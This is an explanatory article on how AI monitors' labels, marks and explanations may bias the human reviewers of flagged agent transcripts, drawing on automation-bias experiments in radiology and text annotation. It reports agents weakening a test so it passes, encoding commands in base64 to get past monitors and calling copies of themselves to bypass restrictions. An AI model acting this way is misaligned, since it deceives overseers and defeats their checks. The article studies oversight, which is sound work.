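# Do AI-generated annotations bias the humans who review flagged transcripts?

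## How AI annotations reach human reviewers, and what counts as bias

Companies that build AI systems keep transcripts, which are full records of conversations and agent runs, including tool calls and, where available, the model's written reasoning. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser.) There are far too many transcripts for people to read, so developers have another AI model, the monitor, read them first. The monitor flags suspect transcripts and passes them to human reviewers with annotations, which may include a category, a severity, highlighted passages and a written explanation. The reviewers usually check the monitor's work with its annotations already on the screen, which may change what they conclude.

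### One transcript from start to finish

In an invented example, a coding agent is asked to repair payment software that fails one of its tests, and the run takes 212 steps. At step 61, after failing to fix the code, the agent edits the test so that it checks less. At step 140, it encodes a command in base64, which rewrites data as a string of ordinary characters, and runs it.

The monitor reads all 212 steps and flags the transcript for human review. It labels the transcript "circumventing restrictions, severity high", marks step 140, and explains briefly that encoding can hide a command from security filters and that the agent gave no reason for using it. The reviewer reads the explanation, jumps to step 140, finds a base64 string at the mark, and has to confirm or dismiss the flag.

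In this case the monitor is wrong about step 140. In steps 136 to 139, the agent tries to write a configuration file full of quotation marks, which the command line keeps mangling, and encoding is an ordinary way to avoid that. The real problem is the weakened test at step 61, which the monitor did not mark. The reviewer can therefore both confirm a concealment that never happened and overlook the weakened test.

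In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor received everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and written reasoning. Its findings included agents encoding commands in base64 to get past monitors and agents calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions. Higher-severity cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes, so the severity label helped determine which transcripts people read.

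The 99.9% figure needs a qualification because two outside researchers, one from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, later found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood on and before July 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The system has also grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that now come before the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The human reviewer may well receive a case that several models have already assessed.

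### What is on the reviewer's screen

Two published tools illustrate what a reviewer works with. Inspect Scout is an open-source program that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed with Meridian Labs. It runs scanners, which AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes as functions that turn input from a transcript into a legible result. A scanner can be a simple keyword search, but the relevant ones here prompt a language model. For example, METR has scanners for reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) and sandbagging (hiding an ability), and its *Running Scout Scans* explains how to run them.

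A reviewer who opens a Scout result sees the scanner's value, the model's explanation, and clickable references to particular messages. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend several of these features in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They advise asking the model for its explanation before its grade, and suggest that a confidence value can help separate clear cases from unclear ones. They recommend citations because scanners "sometimes claim content is present when it's clearly not there". Their worked example sorts agents' refusals into four grades, from no refusal to a persistent one.

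Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, has a sparser default. For each transcript, the AI judge returns "match" or "no match" and an explanation with clickable citations. In the example label set in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, human auditors fill in the same two fields, a label and an explanation.

Between them, such systems produce six types of annotation, and they leave the reviewer with quite different amounts of work:

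- A flag sends the transcript to a person, and is itself a piece of information, since its presence in the queue tells the reviewer that the monitor found something.
- A label names a category or a severity.
- A mark steers the eye to one passage.
- An explanation supplies an argument that the reviewer would otherwise have had to construct or refute alone.
- A summary can replace the reading altogether.
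- A confidence score tells the reviewer how far to rely on everything else, and is only as good as the model's knowledge of its own error rate.

Scout also has an editor for human labels, which reviewers can open beside the scanner's result, so they can see the model's answer while entering their own judgement. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* calls it "often very natural" to create reference cases this way, since people who look through results form views about whether the scanner works. Dubois and colleagues, however, advise that raters who produce reference labels should ideally not see the scanner's outputs. The two sources overlap, as three of that paper's authors work at Meridian Labs.

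### Bias as a difference between two verdicts

METR's summer 2026 investigation of an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why this might matter outside the laboratory. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to get through and acknowledged delegating much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents" (METR, 2026). The investigators also warned that their subjective impressions were "likely colored by analysis agents' biases" (quoted in Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

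In one of the errors, which Semafor reported, an analysis agent failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where agents were plotting.

METR's people caught that one. How many they did not catch, and how far the rest of the AI analysis moved their conclusions, nobody can say from the investigation alone, because no second team read the same transcripts unaided. That missing comparison is what the definition of bias has to supply. Take a single transcript and two similar groups of reviewers. One group sees the monitor's annotations and the other sees the bare transcript. The bias is the difference between the shares that confirm:

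bias = (share confirming with the annotation) − (share confirming without it)

Suppose that 30% of unaided reviewers would call step 140 a concealment, and 65% would do so if they saw the label and the mark. The annotation then raises the share by 35 percentage points. Since no concealment took place, this bias is harmful because it moves verdicts away from the truth. The same increase would be beneficial on a transcript where an agent was hiding a command.

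A flag is evidence, so it is reasonable for a reviewer to be influenced by it. Psychologists call it automation bias when people give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Agreement with the monitor therefore doesn't prove bias. A reviewer who confirms 95% of flags may be approving them without checking, or the monitor may be very accurate.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is a clean example of the method because it includes a control condition without the aid. Participants prescribed drugs with or without software that raises alerts about prescribing errors. The software cut their errors by 58.8% when it was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. If both percentages applied to the same baseline, the software would have to be wrong in about 40% of cases before the harm cancelled the benefit (58.8 ÷ (58.8 + 86.6) ≈ 0.40). This estimate is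 rough, and it favors the aid if the cases it gets wrong are also the dangerous ones. It also ignores that the cases where a monitor is wrong count most, since a company that trusted its monitor in every case would not need a reviewer.

### Commission, omission and anchoring

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave the usual definition of automation bias, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring). They divided the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is accepting incorrect output from the aid, as when the reviewer confirms the concealment at step 140. An omission error is missing a real problem because the aid did not flag it, like the weakened test at step 61. The prescribing experiment found both types.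 Its participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software.

People often rely on a cue instead of searching for themselves because it helps them get through their work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise coding agents and found people choosing efficient oversight over perfect oversight and treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They would have missed the agent at step 61. Most of the 17 worked for one company, so the finding is suggestive at best. A related idea, automation complacency, concerns when people stop checking. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several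 tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The article adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

Anchoring is a broader tendency in which a value or verdict that people see before forming their own pulls their judgment towards it. A reviewer who reads "severity high" may start from "high" and adjust downwards too little, and might do the same if a colleague had written the label. Anchoring and trust in machines can occur together and look identical in the results. An experimenter can try to separate them by showing the same label twice, attributed once to the monitor and once to a person. If verdicts shift equally, trust in machines is probably not the cause.

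A reviewer can make an omission error only in a transcript they see. The reviewer had the transcript containing step 61 open and would have found that step by reading more carefully. If the same agent weakens another test the next day and the monitor does not flag the run, no reviewer sees the transcript, so no reviewer has made a mistake. Hiding the monitor's marks could help reviewers notice an unmarked passage, but it would not bring them an unflagged run. The company can catch such runs and learn how much its monitor misses only if someone reads a sample of unflagged transcripts, as Dubois and colleagues advise for any scanner that reports only positive detections.

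### Measuring accuracy

The performance of a monitor or reviewer can be described by its sensitivity, the share of real problems it detects, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. Hall and Thompson tested AI models as auditors of agent transcripts and found that, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. For sandbagging, that is a sensitivity of around 80% and a specificity of 95%.

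The share of such a monitor's flags that are correct depends on prevalence, the share of all transcripts that contain a real problem. Imagine 10,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain sandbagging. The monitor flags 16 of the 20, or 80%. It also flags 5% of the 9,980 harmless ones, which makes 499 false alarms. The reviewer's queue then holds 515 transcripts, of which about 3% contain sandbagging (this percentage is the monitor's precision). If the reviewer confirms 90% of the real cases in the queue, the pipeline detects 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%, of the sandbagging.

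Sensitivity and specificity tend to trade off against each other. A reviewer who confirms everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, splits performance into two quantities. The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is how well a person tells real problems from harmless cases. The second, the cut-off, is how much evidence the person demands before confirming.

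In the simplest version of the theory, each transcript gives the reviewer some impression of guilt. Impressions of harmless and of guilty transcripts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′, and the cut-off is a line somewhere along the scale. Write H for the share of real problems confirmed, F for the share of harmless cases wrongly confirmed, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the cut-off is c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), where zero is neutral and a negative value means that the reviewer confirms more readily. Some invented figures show how the two come apart:

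| Reviewer's situation | Real problems confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare transcript | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Annotation that only makes the reviewer readier to confirm | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Annotation that helps the reviewer tell cases apart | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |

Both annotations raise sensitivity from 84% to 93%, but the first nearly doubles false confirmations and doesn't improve reviewers' ability to tell real problems from false alarms. A company that counted only the problems caught would miss this difference. An annotation can also lower d′, for instance by drawing attention to a harmless passage and away from one that shows a real problem. This is worse than a changed cut-off, because a company can adjust the cut-off by asking reviewers for more or less evidence, but that wouldn't restore their ability to tell cases apart.

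### Computer-aided detection

Most of what researchers know about these effects comes from medicine, where radiologists have used computer aids for decades and experiments have measured how the aids change their verdicts. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious regions on a scan for the reader, the person interpreting it. CAD can also stand for computer-aided diagnosis, and *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasound for Pancreatic Disorders* distinguishes CADe, which finds lesions in an image, from CADx, which classifies them. In transcript review, the mark on step 140 corresponds to CADe, and the label "circumventing restrictions" corresponds to CADx.

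Hospitals can bring in the aid at three different points. Two of these are as a concurrent reader and as a second reader, terms defined in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging. With a concurrent reader, the radiologist has the software's results from the start. With a second reader, the radiologist reads the scan unaided before switching the software on. The guide reports that for chest scans the concurrent arrangement was faster in several studies, with minimally poorer performance. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* explains that a second reader takes longer because the radiologist must go back over the scan to assess the marks before settling on the final findings.

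In the third arrangement, called first reader, the software goes through everything and the human looks only at what it selected. This saves the most labour, but *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* notes that it also requires the most accurate software, because no person sees a nodule that the software misses.

Breast screening uses the term "second reader" differently from the chest-scan literature. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* brings together thirteen publications in which AI acts as a second, independent reader, as triage that decides how many humans (if any) read an examination, or as an annotator while humans keep the decision. There, a "second reader" is software that produces its own reading alongside a radiologist's, whereas in the chest-scan literature it is an aid that the same radiologist consults late in the reading.

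A safety queue like the one described above combines two of the arrangements. The monitor acts as a first reader when it selects which transcripts people will see, and as a concurrent reader when the reviewer opens a transcript that already shows the label, the mark and the rationale. In principle, it would be simple to make the monitor a second reader by having the reviewer record a verdict on the bare transcript before seeing the annotations. But the reviewer would then have to read the whole transcript unaided, which is what put radiologists off, and some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

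## How a displayed label shifts the reviewer's verdict

A label can change a reviewer's verdict without changing how the reviewer understands the transcript. If the monitor labels a run "serious", the reviewer may find its steps no more suspicious than a colleague who saw no label does, but confirm the flag on weaker evidence. In signal detection theory, this means the label has lowered the reviewer's cut-off without changing d′, the measure of how well the reviewer distinguishes real problems from false alarms.

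### What a moved cut-off does

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral cut-off. The bell curve for harmless transcripts peaks 0.75 standard deviations below the neutral point, and the curve for real problems peaks 0.75 above it. The reviewer confirms every transcript whose impression lies above the cut-off c, which gives

share of real problems confirmed = Φ(0.75 − c)

share of harmless cases confirmed = Φ(−0.75 − c)

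where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. (It reverses the function z in the formula for d′.) Suppose that a "serious" label lowers the cut-off by 0.5 and a "benign" label raises it by 0.5:

| Label on the screen | c | Real problems confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| "Serious" | −0.5 | 89% | 40% |
| "Benign" | +0.5 | 60% | 11% |

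When the reviewer sees the label "serious", they catch 12 more of every hundred real problems and wrongly confirm 17 more of every hundred harmless cases. A real queue contains far more harmless cases than real problems. The queue imagined earlier held 515 flagged transcripts, 16 of which contained sandbagging. Without labels, this reviewer would confirm 12 of the 16 and 113 of the 499 harmless ones. If the monitor labelled the whole queue "serious", the reviewer would confirm 14 of the 16 and 200 of the 499. The label would therefore add two correct findings and 87 false ones, and somebody would have to investigate each false one.

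A flagged transcript would seldom carry the label "benign", but "low severity" might have the same effect. If so, the reviewer would miss four in ten real problems.

This reviewer judges 77% of cases correctly with no label, 89% with a right label (a real problem labelled "serious" or a harmless case labelled "benign") and 60% with a wrong label. An experimenter who compared only right labels with wrong ones would report a gap of almost 30 points, of which 12 are the benefit of the right labels. Labels would make this reviewer more accurate overall if more than 59% of them were right, provided the monitor erred equally often on real problems and on harmless cases.

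So some movement is sensible. The ideal shift is ln(r) ÷ d′, where r is how many times more often the monitor attaches the label to real problems than to harmless cases. If it labels 60% of the real problems in the queue "serious" and 28% of the harmless cases, r is about 2.1, and with a d′ of 1.5 the ideal shift is about 0.5. A reviewer who lowers the cut-off by 1 instead is showing automation bias. The formula assumes that the monitor and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. A base64 string looks suspicious to a language model and to a person for much the same reason, so the label adds less to the reviewer's own impression than the monitor's track record suggests.

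A worthless label makes the reviewer's verdicts less accurate, which is easy to mistake for a loss of skill at reading transcripts. Suppose "serious" and "benign" are assigned to transcripts at random, half and half, and the reviewer's cut-off still moves by 0.5 each way. Over the whole queue, the reviewer confirms about 75% of the real problems and 25% of the harmless cases, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.3 instead of 1.5. The reviewer reads transcripts as well as before. The drop comes from the shifting cut-off, which an analyst would notice only by separating the transcripts by label.

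### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment with planted wrong labels, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists categorised 50 mammograms using BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The researchers displayed a category next to each mammogram, which they had chosen themselves but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

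Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the readers' average experience with mammograms, which is short in two of the three groups:

| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
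| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, but their accuracy differed widely when it was wrong. The novices were also more inclined than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias in those cases, against 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the novices' median rating was nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. The suggested category may not explain the whole effect, since the interface pictured in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, could also display a heatmap.

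The novices' 60-point drop combines what they lost under wrong suggestions with what they gained under right ones. The experiment can't separate the two because no reader rated a mammogram without a suggestion, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. If the novices would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 50 points and right ones raised it by 10. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points and right ones raised it by 40.

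A cruder comparison, which needs no unaided readings, is between the readers and the suggestions themselves. The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%, an artificially low rate. If the novices' two percentages hold for the 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions, they rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. By the same calculation, the very experienced readers rated about 71% correctly, roughly the same as copying.

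A second uncertainty concerns the images. If the wrong suggestions fell on the same 12 mammograms for every reader, those 12 may have been harder than the other 28, and part of the drop would then have occurred without any suggestions. This is plausible because a related experiment involving three of the same researchers was designed that way. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes how 92 radiologists saw the same 15 mammograms in the same order, with one suggestion for each breast and the same 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half too low, which prevents a general tendency towards caution from being mistaken for reliance on the AI. The radiologists' verdicts followed both right and wrong suggestions, but any difference in difficulty between the images still affects the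 comparison.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases. Each case had two versions, one with a fitting estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate, typically about 40 percentage points away. Each resident saw only one version of a case. Junior residents made correct management decisions 77% of the time with fitting estimates and 45% with misleading ones, while senior residents' rate fell only from 91% to 89%. Because the same cases appeared with both kinds of estimate, their difficulty can't explain the juniors' drop.

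The residents judged written reports, not images, which brings this experiment closer to transcript review than most of the medical ones. Its weaknesses are that each group had only ten residents, a language model wrote the cases, two radiologists set the correct answers by consensus, and nobody judged a case without an estimate. The most dangerous result was that the juniors' correct management decisions fell from 92% to 48% for cancers that the estimate presented as low-risk. The juniors' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 3 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4 when it was right, so a reviewer can evidently doubt a label and still reach the wrong answer.

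Two experiments recorded unaided verdicts for comparison. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment that Filippo Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided and then, at least a month later, with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they saw it after a first reading, they gave up a correct verdict for it in 34% of cases. Surprisingly, the recommendations had nearly as much effect on radiologists who had already reached a verdict. The two percentages are not quite comparable, though, because some of the radiologists who "followed" a wrong recommendation would have chosen the same category without it.

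The other experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, suggests the opposite. People diagnosed radiographs, saw the AI's feedback and could then revise their diagnoses. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6. At those rates, the feedback would lower overall accuracy only if it were wrong in more than about 74% of cases, or 58% for students.

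### Who gives way, and to whom

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists check brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can rupture and bleed. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. This experiment comes closest to the definition of bias as a difference between two verdicts, because the same people judged the same spots both ways. Half the scans had at least one false mark, usually on a harmless loop or widening of a vessel.

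The readers were three novices, three board-certified radiologists and three specialists in brain imaging. Without the marks, the novices were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings, compared with 7 when they saw the marks. The board-certified radiologists went from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the specialists stayed at 19. The novices also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the marks, up from 9 without them.

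These novices make a good test of the cut-off account. With the software, they found every aneurysm, up from 69%, and wrongly reported one in 34% of the patients who had none, up from 19%, though the second increase could be chance. Their rates without the software give a d′ of about 1.4. If the marks had only lowered the cut-off until false reports reached 34%, the novices should have found about 83% of the aneurysms. They found all of them, so the marks probably also helped them see aneurysms they would have overlooked. The estimate is rough, and the scans favoured the software because the experiment did not test what happens when it misses an aneurysm. But the result suggests that the same annotation can help people see more and also make them too easily convinced.

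Residents in another experiment gave much the same mixture of reasons for revising a mammogram rating after seeing AI output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence and kept the category, trust was the main reason. A label that sends a reviewer back to step 140 might help them learn something about the transcript, but if it only makes them more confident, they have learned only the monitor's assessment.

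Experience does not always protect reviewers from wrong labels. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists with almost 11 years of practice got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images right. Pesapane's most experienced readers followed 30% of the wrong recommendations that they saw before deciding, against 42% for the least experienced, though each group had just two readers. Some experienced reviewers did better. The senior residents were not swayed by misleading risk estimates, and the specialists' verdicts on aneurysms did not change. But the aneurysm result rests on three specialists and 30 readings, too few to rule out a modest effect.

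One possible explanation for the mixed results is that some labels are easier to check than others. A false mark on a brain scan points to a particular vessel, which a specialist can inspect and recognise as a harmless loop. A BI-RADS category sums up the whole image, and neighbouring categories can both seem defensible. If this explanation is right, a reviewer who knows the command line well should be hard to mislead about step 140, where four failed attempts to write a file explain the encoding. But even a veteran may be swayed by a "severity high" label, because there is no single step to check it against. The experiments above did not test this explanation directly, and they differ in their material, the skill of their readers and the size of the planted errors.

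Readers can also go along with a label they don't believe. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to recommend a follow-up for anything the AI had marked, because of the legal consequences of being wrong. Another said that a radiologist who disagrees with the software has to justify it to the referring doctor. A safety reviewer may face similar pressure to agree. If the reviewer dismisses a "serious" flag and the agent later causes damage, there will be a record of who dismissed it. Better training in reading transcripts would not relieve that pressure, because the reviewer has not misread the transcript.

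*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that helps distinguish anchoring from trust in machines. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. They seem to have been deferring to the advice regardless of its source.

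In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, readers were even more skeptical of the AI. They gave the second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or a human had already judged. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. But they also dismissed a few of the cancers that the AI had correctly identified. The AI arm was less accurate overall (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI's first opinions included more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

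These results make it risky to treat the name "automation bias" as an explanation. A company that replaced the monitor's label with one from a junior colleague might see its reviewers' verdicts shift by the same amount. Sánchez is also cautious about the size of the effect in the mammogram experiment, because the AI was simulated, its 12 errors in 40 far exceeded the error rate of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for any patient. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible, but not how often they would go wrong in routine screening. People also give some bad prompts a second look. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong.

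### Labels on text

People were correcting machine-made labels on text long before language models existed. In what linguists call pre-annotation, a program tags each word or passage and a person checks and corrects the tags. This saves time and money, as Mikulová and colleagues found in 2023. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) traces the worry about it back to Fort and Sagot, who studied part-of-speech tagging in 2010. People who start from a machine's tags tend to make systematic errors, while people who start from scratch make more random ones. When several people label the same item and the majority decides, random errors mostly cancel out, but errors that everyone has taken from the same machine don't.

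Systematic errors also make the usual check on quality, agreement between annotators, less reliable. Lingren and colleagues used this check when they pre-annotated clinical trial announcements in 2012 and 2014. Beck and colleagues object that people who have all seen the same suggestions may agree for that reason alone. If three reviewers confirm step 140 after reading the same explanation, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had found the step independently.

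Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how large this effect can be when a language model suggests the labels. They recruited 410 annotators through an online platform and gave them excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 and vaccination, and the annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions either as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

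Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, 40% had majority support among unaided annotators, compared with 81% to 87% among annotators who saw the suggestions, depending on the form the suggestions took. All five annotators endorsed 8% of the suggestions when they worked without assistance and 38% when they saw highlighted answers. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

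Annotators seemed to take no less care when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. They failed the simple test questions hidden in the task no more often than without suggestions, and they spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, though part of the extra time probably went to a question about how good the suggestions were. They were also more confident that they had understood the task. Checking for hurried or inattentive reviewers would therefore not have revealed bias here.

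Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the annotators' majority verdicts using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority verdicts of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, but the verdicts came from different annotators.

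### Could the annotators have improved?

Because the conversations had no answer key, we can't tell from that rise whether the suggestions made annotators more or less accurate. The unaided majority is not a very reliable guide either. In a preliminary exercise, annotators agreed with each other only to a low or medium degree, and someone choosing among 20 labels can easily forget one that applies, which the suggestions could have helped with. In the main experiment, unaided majorities applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while majorities who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. The unaided annotators may have missed 15 speakers who mentioned data, or GPT-4 may apply the label too loosely.

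A comparison between two models offers some support for the kinder reading. Schroeder and colleagues also collected labels from Llama, an open model from Meta, and compared them with GPT-4's. The two models agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the majority label from people working unaided (0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama). This could happen if both models applied the codebook well and the people applied it erratically. It could also happen if the models made the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data, and models do share mistakes of this kind.

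Llama's own experimental arm provides a better test. Some annotators saw Llama's suggestions instead of GPT-4's, and Llama's F1 against their majority labels rose to 0.79, the same score GPT-4 reached against the annotators who saw its suggestions. If suggestions helped people find the right answer, both groups should have chosen roughly the same labels. If people were mainly following the suggestions, each group's labels should have been close to those of the model it saw. The identical scores look like the result of following, but they don't prove it, because two sets of labels that agree with each other at 0.62 could both agree at about 0.79 with a third set, which could be the correct one.

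The main results score each model only against annotators who saw that model's own suggestions. Scoring GPT-4 against the annotators who saw Llama's suggestions, and Llama against those who saw GPT-4's, would settle whether the suggestions improved the annotations or only biased them toward the model's labels. If the annotations improved, these scores should rise nearly as much as those in the main results.

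The change in agreement with assistance differed between labels. GPT-4 and the unaided annotators already agreed well on "discussion of post-pandemic future", with an F1 of 0.81, and assistance left it at 0.81. On "health education and support", where they had hardly agreed, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 with assistance. Forgetfulness could explain a gap of that size, but Schroeder and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the label in a different sense from the annotators, who then adopted that sense along with GPT-4's answers.

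The experiment shows that suggestions shifted people's judgments substantially, but not how much of that shift was harmful. This uncertainty may be usual for a label such as "circumventing restrictions". Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether an agent that rewrites a test has circumvented anything, and if a monitor always answers yes, they will gradually adopt the definition its answers imply. That might be acceptable if the company had chosen the definition deliberately, but in practice nobody may notice that the label's meaning has changed.

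Greater agreement can also come with greater accuracy. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, which had a reference answer to score readers against, found that AI help raised agreement between readers from 26% to 72%. Their AUC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 50%, rose from 68.9% to 90.0%. The readers accepted 76% of the AI's false alarms, but they still improved because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

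### Errors that people can check, and errors that they can't

Beck and colleagues chose a task with definite answers. They recruited 2,784 participants online and asked each to check ten tables from company reports, each shown with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors, which they modelled on mistakes language models had made on the same kind of tables.

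Participants caught a wrong digit in the suggested number 82% of the time. They caught a number taken from the wrong year or type of emissions in the table about 77% of the time. They caught errors in applying the rules about what counts as a company's emissions 31% of the time, although a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. Another suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

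Transcript review has a clear parallel. A reviewer can check the transcript and quickly see that a monitor has cited a command the agent never ran. But when a monitor quotes the right command and wrongly calls it concealment, the mistake is about a rule. If the parallel holds, reviewers will most often let through mistakes of this second kind, which are the ones where a company most needs a second opinion.

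The evidence for it is limited, despite the 2,784 participants. Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which contained an error. The result for each type of error therefore rests on very few tables, and one confusing table could account for much of the difference. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. People who had to find the figure themselves might have misapplied the rules just as often, in which case the problem would be the difficulty of the task rather than the suggestion. Participants caught 31% of the errors, so human review was a poor safeguard against them, but this doesn't show that the label caused the failure.

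The experiment was better suited to testing what affects people's willingness to overrule a suggestion, since the researchers varied three conditions at random. One was the effort required to reject a figure. Half of the participants only had to click, and the other half also had to enter the correct value. According to the abstract, this extra work "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Yet in the results section, participants who had to enter corrections were slightly more accurate (68%) than those who did not (66%), and this difference disappears in the regression analysis.

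The abstract and the accuracy figures are consistent because the extra work made participants demand more evidence before rejecting a suggestion. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Whether such a shift is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. The shift also suggests that a company can influence its reviewers' verdicts without displaying any label. Reviewers will probably confirm too many flags if dismissing one requires a written reason and confirming it takes one click, and dismiss too many if confirming one opens a long incident form.

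The other two conditions had no measurable effect. The first three suggestions were all right for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no difference to how people treated the next seven. That is surprising, because other researchers deliberately build up trust first. Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct marks before the first session. Three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind about AI, particularly if nobody tells them which suggestions were wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants didn't help either, but it was worth only £0.75, so this result is weak evidence about larger incentives.

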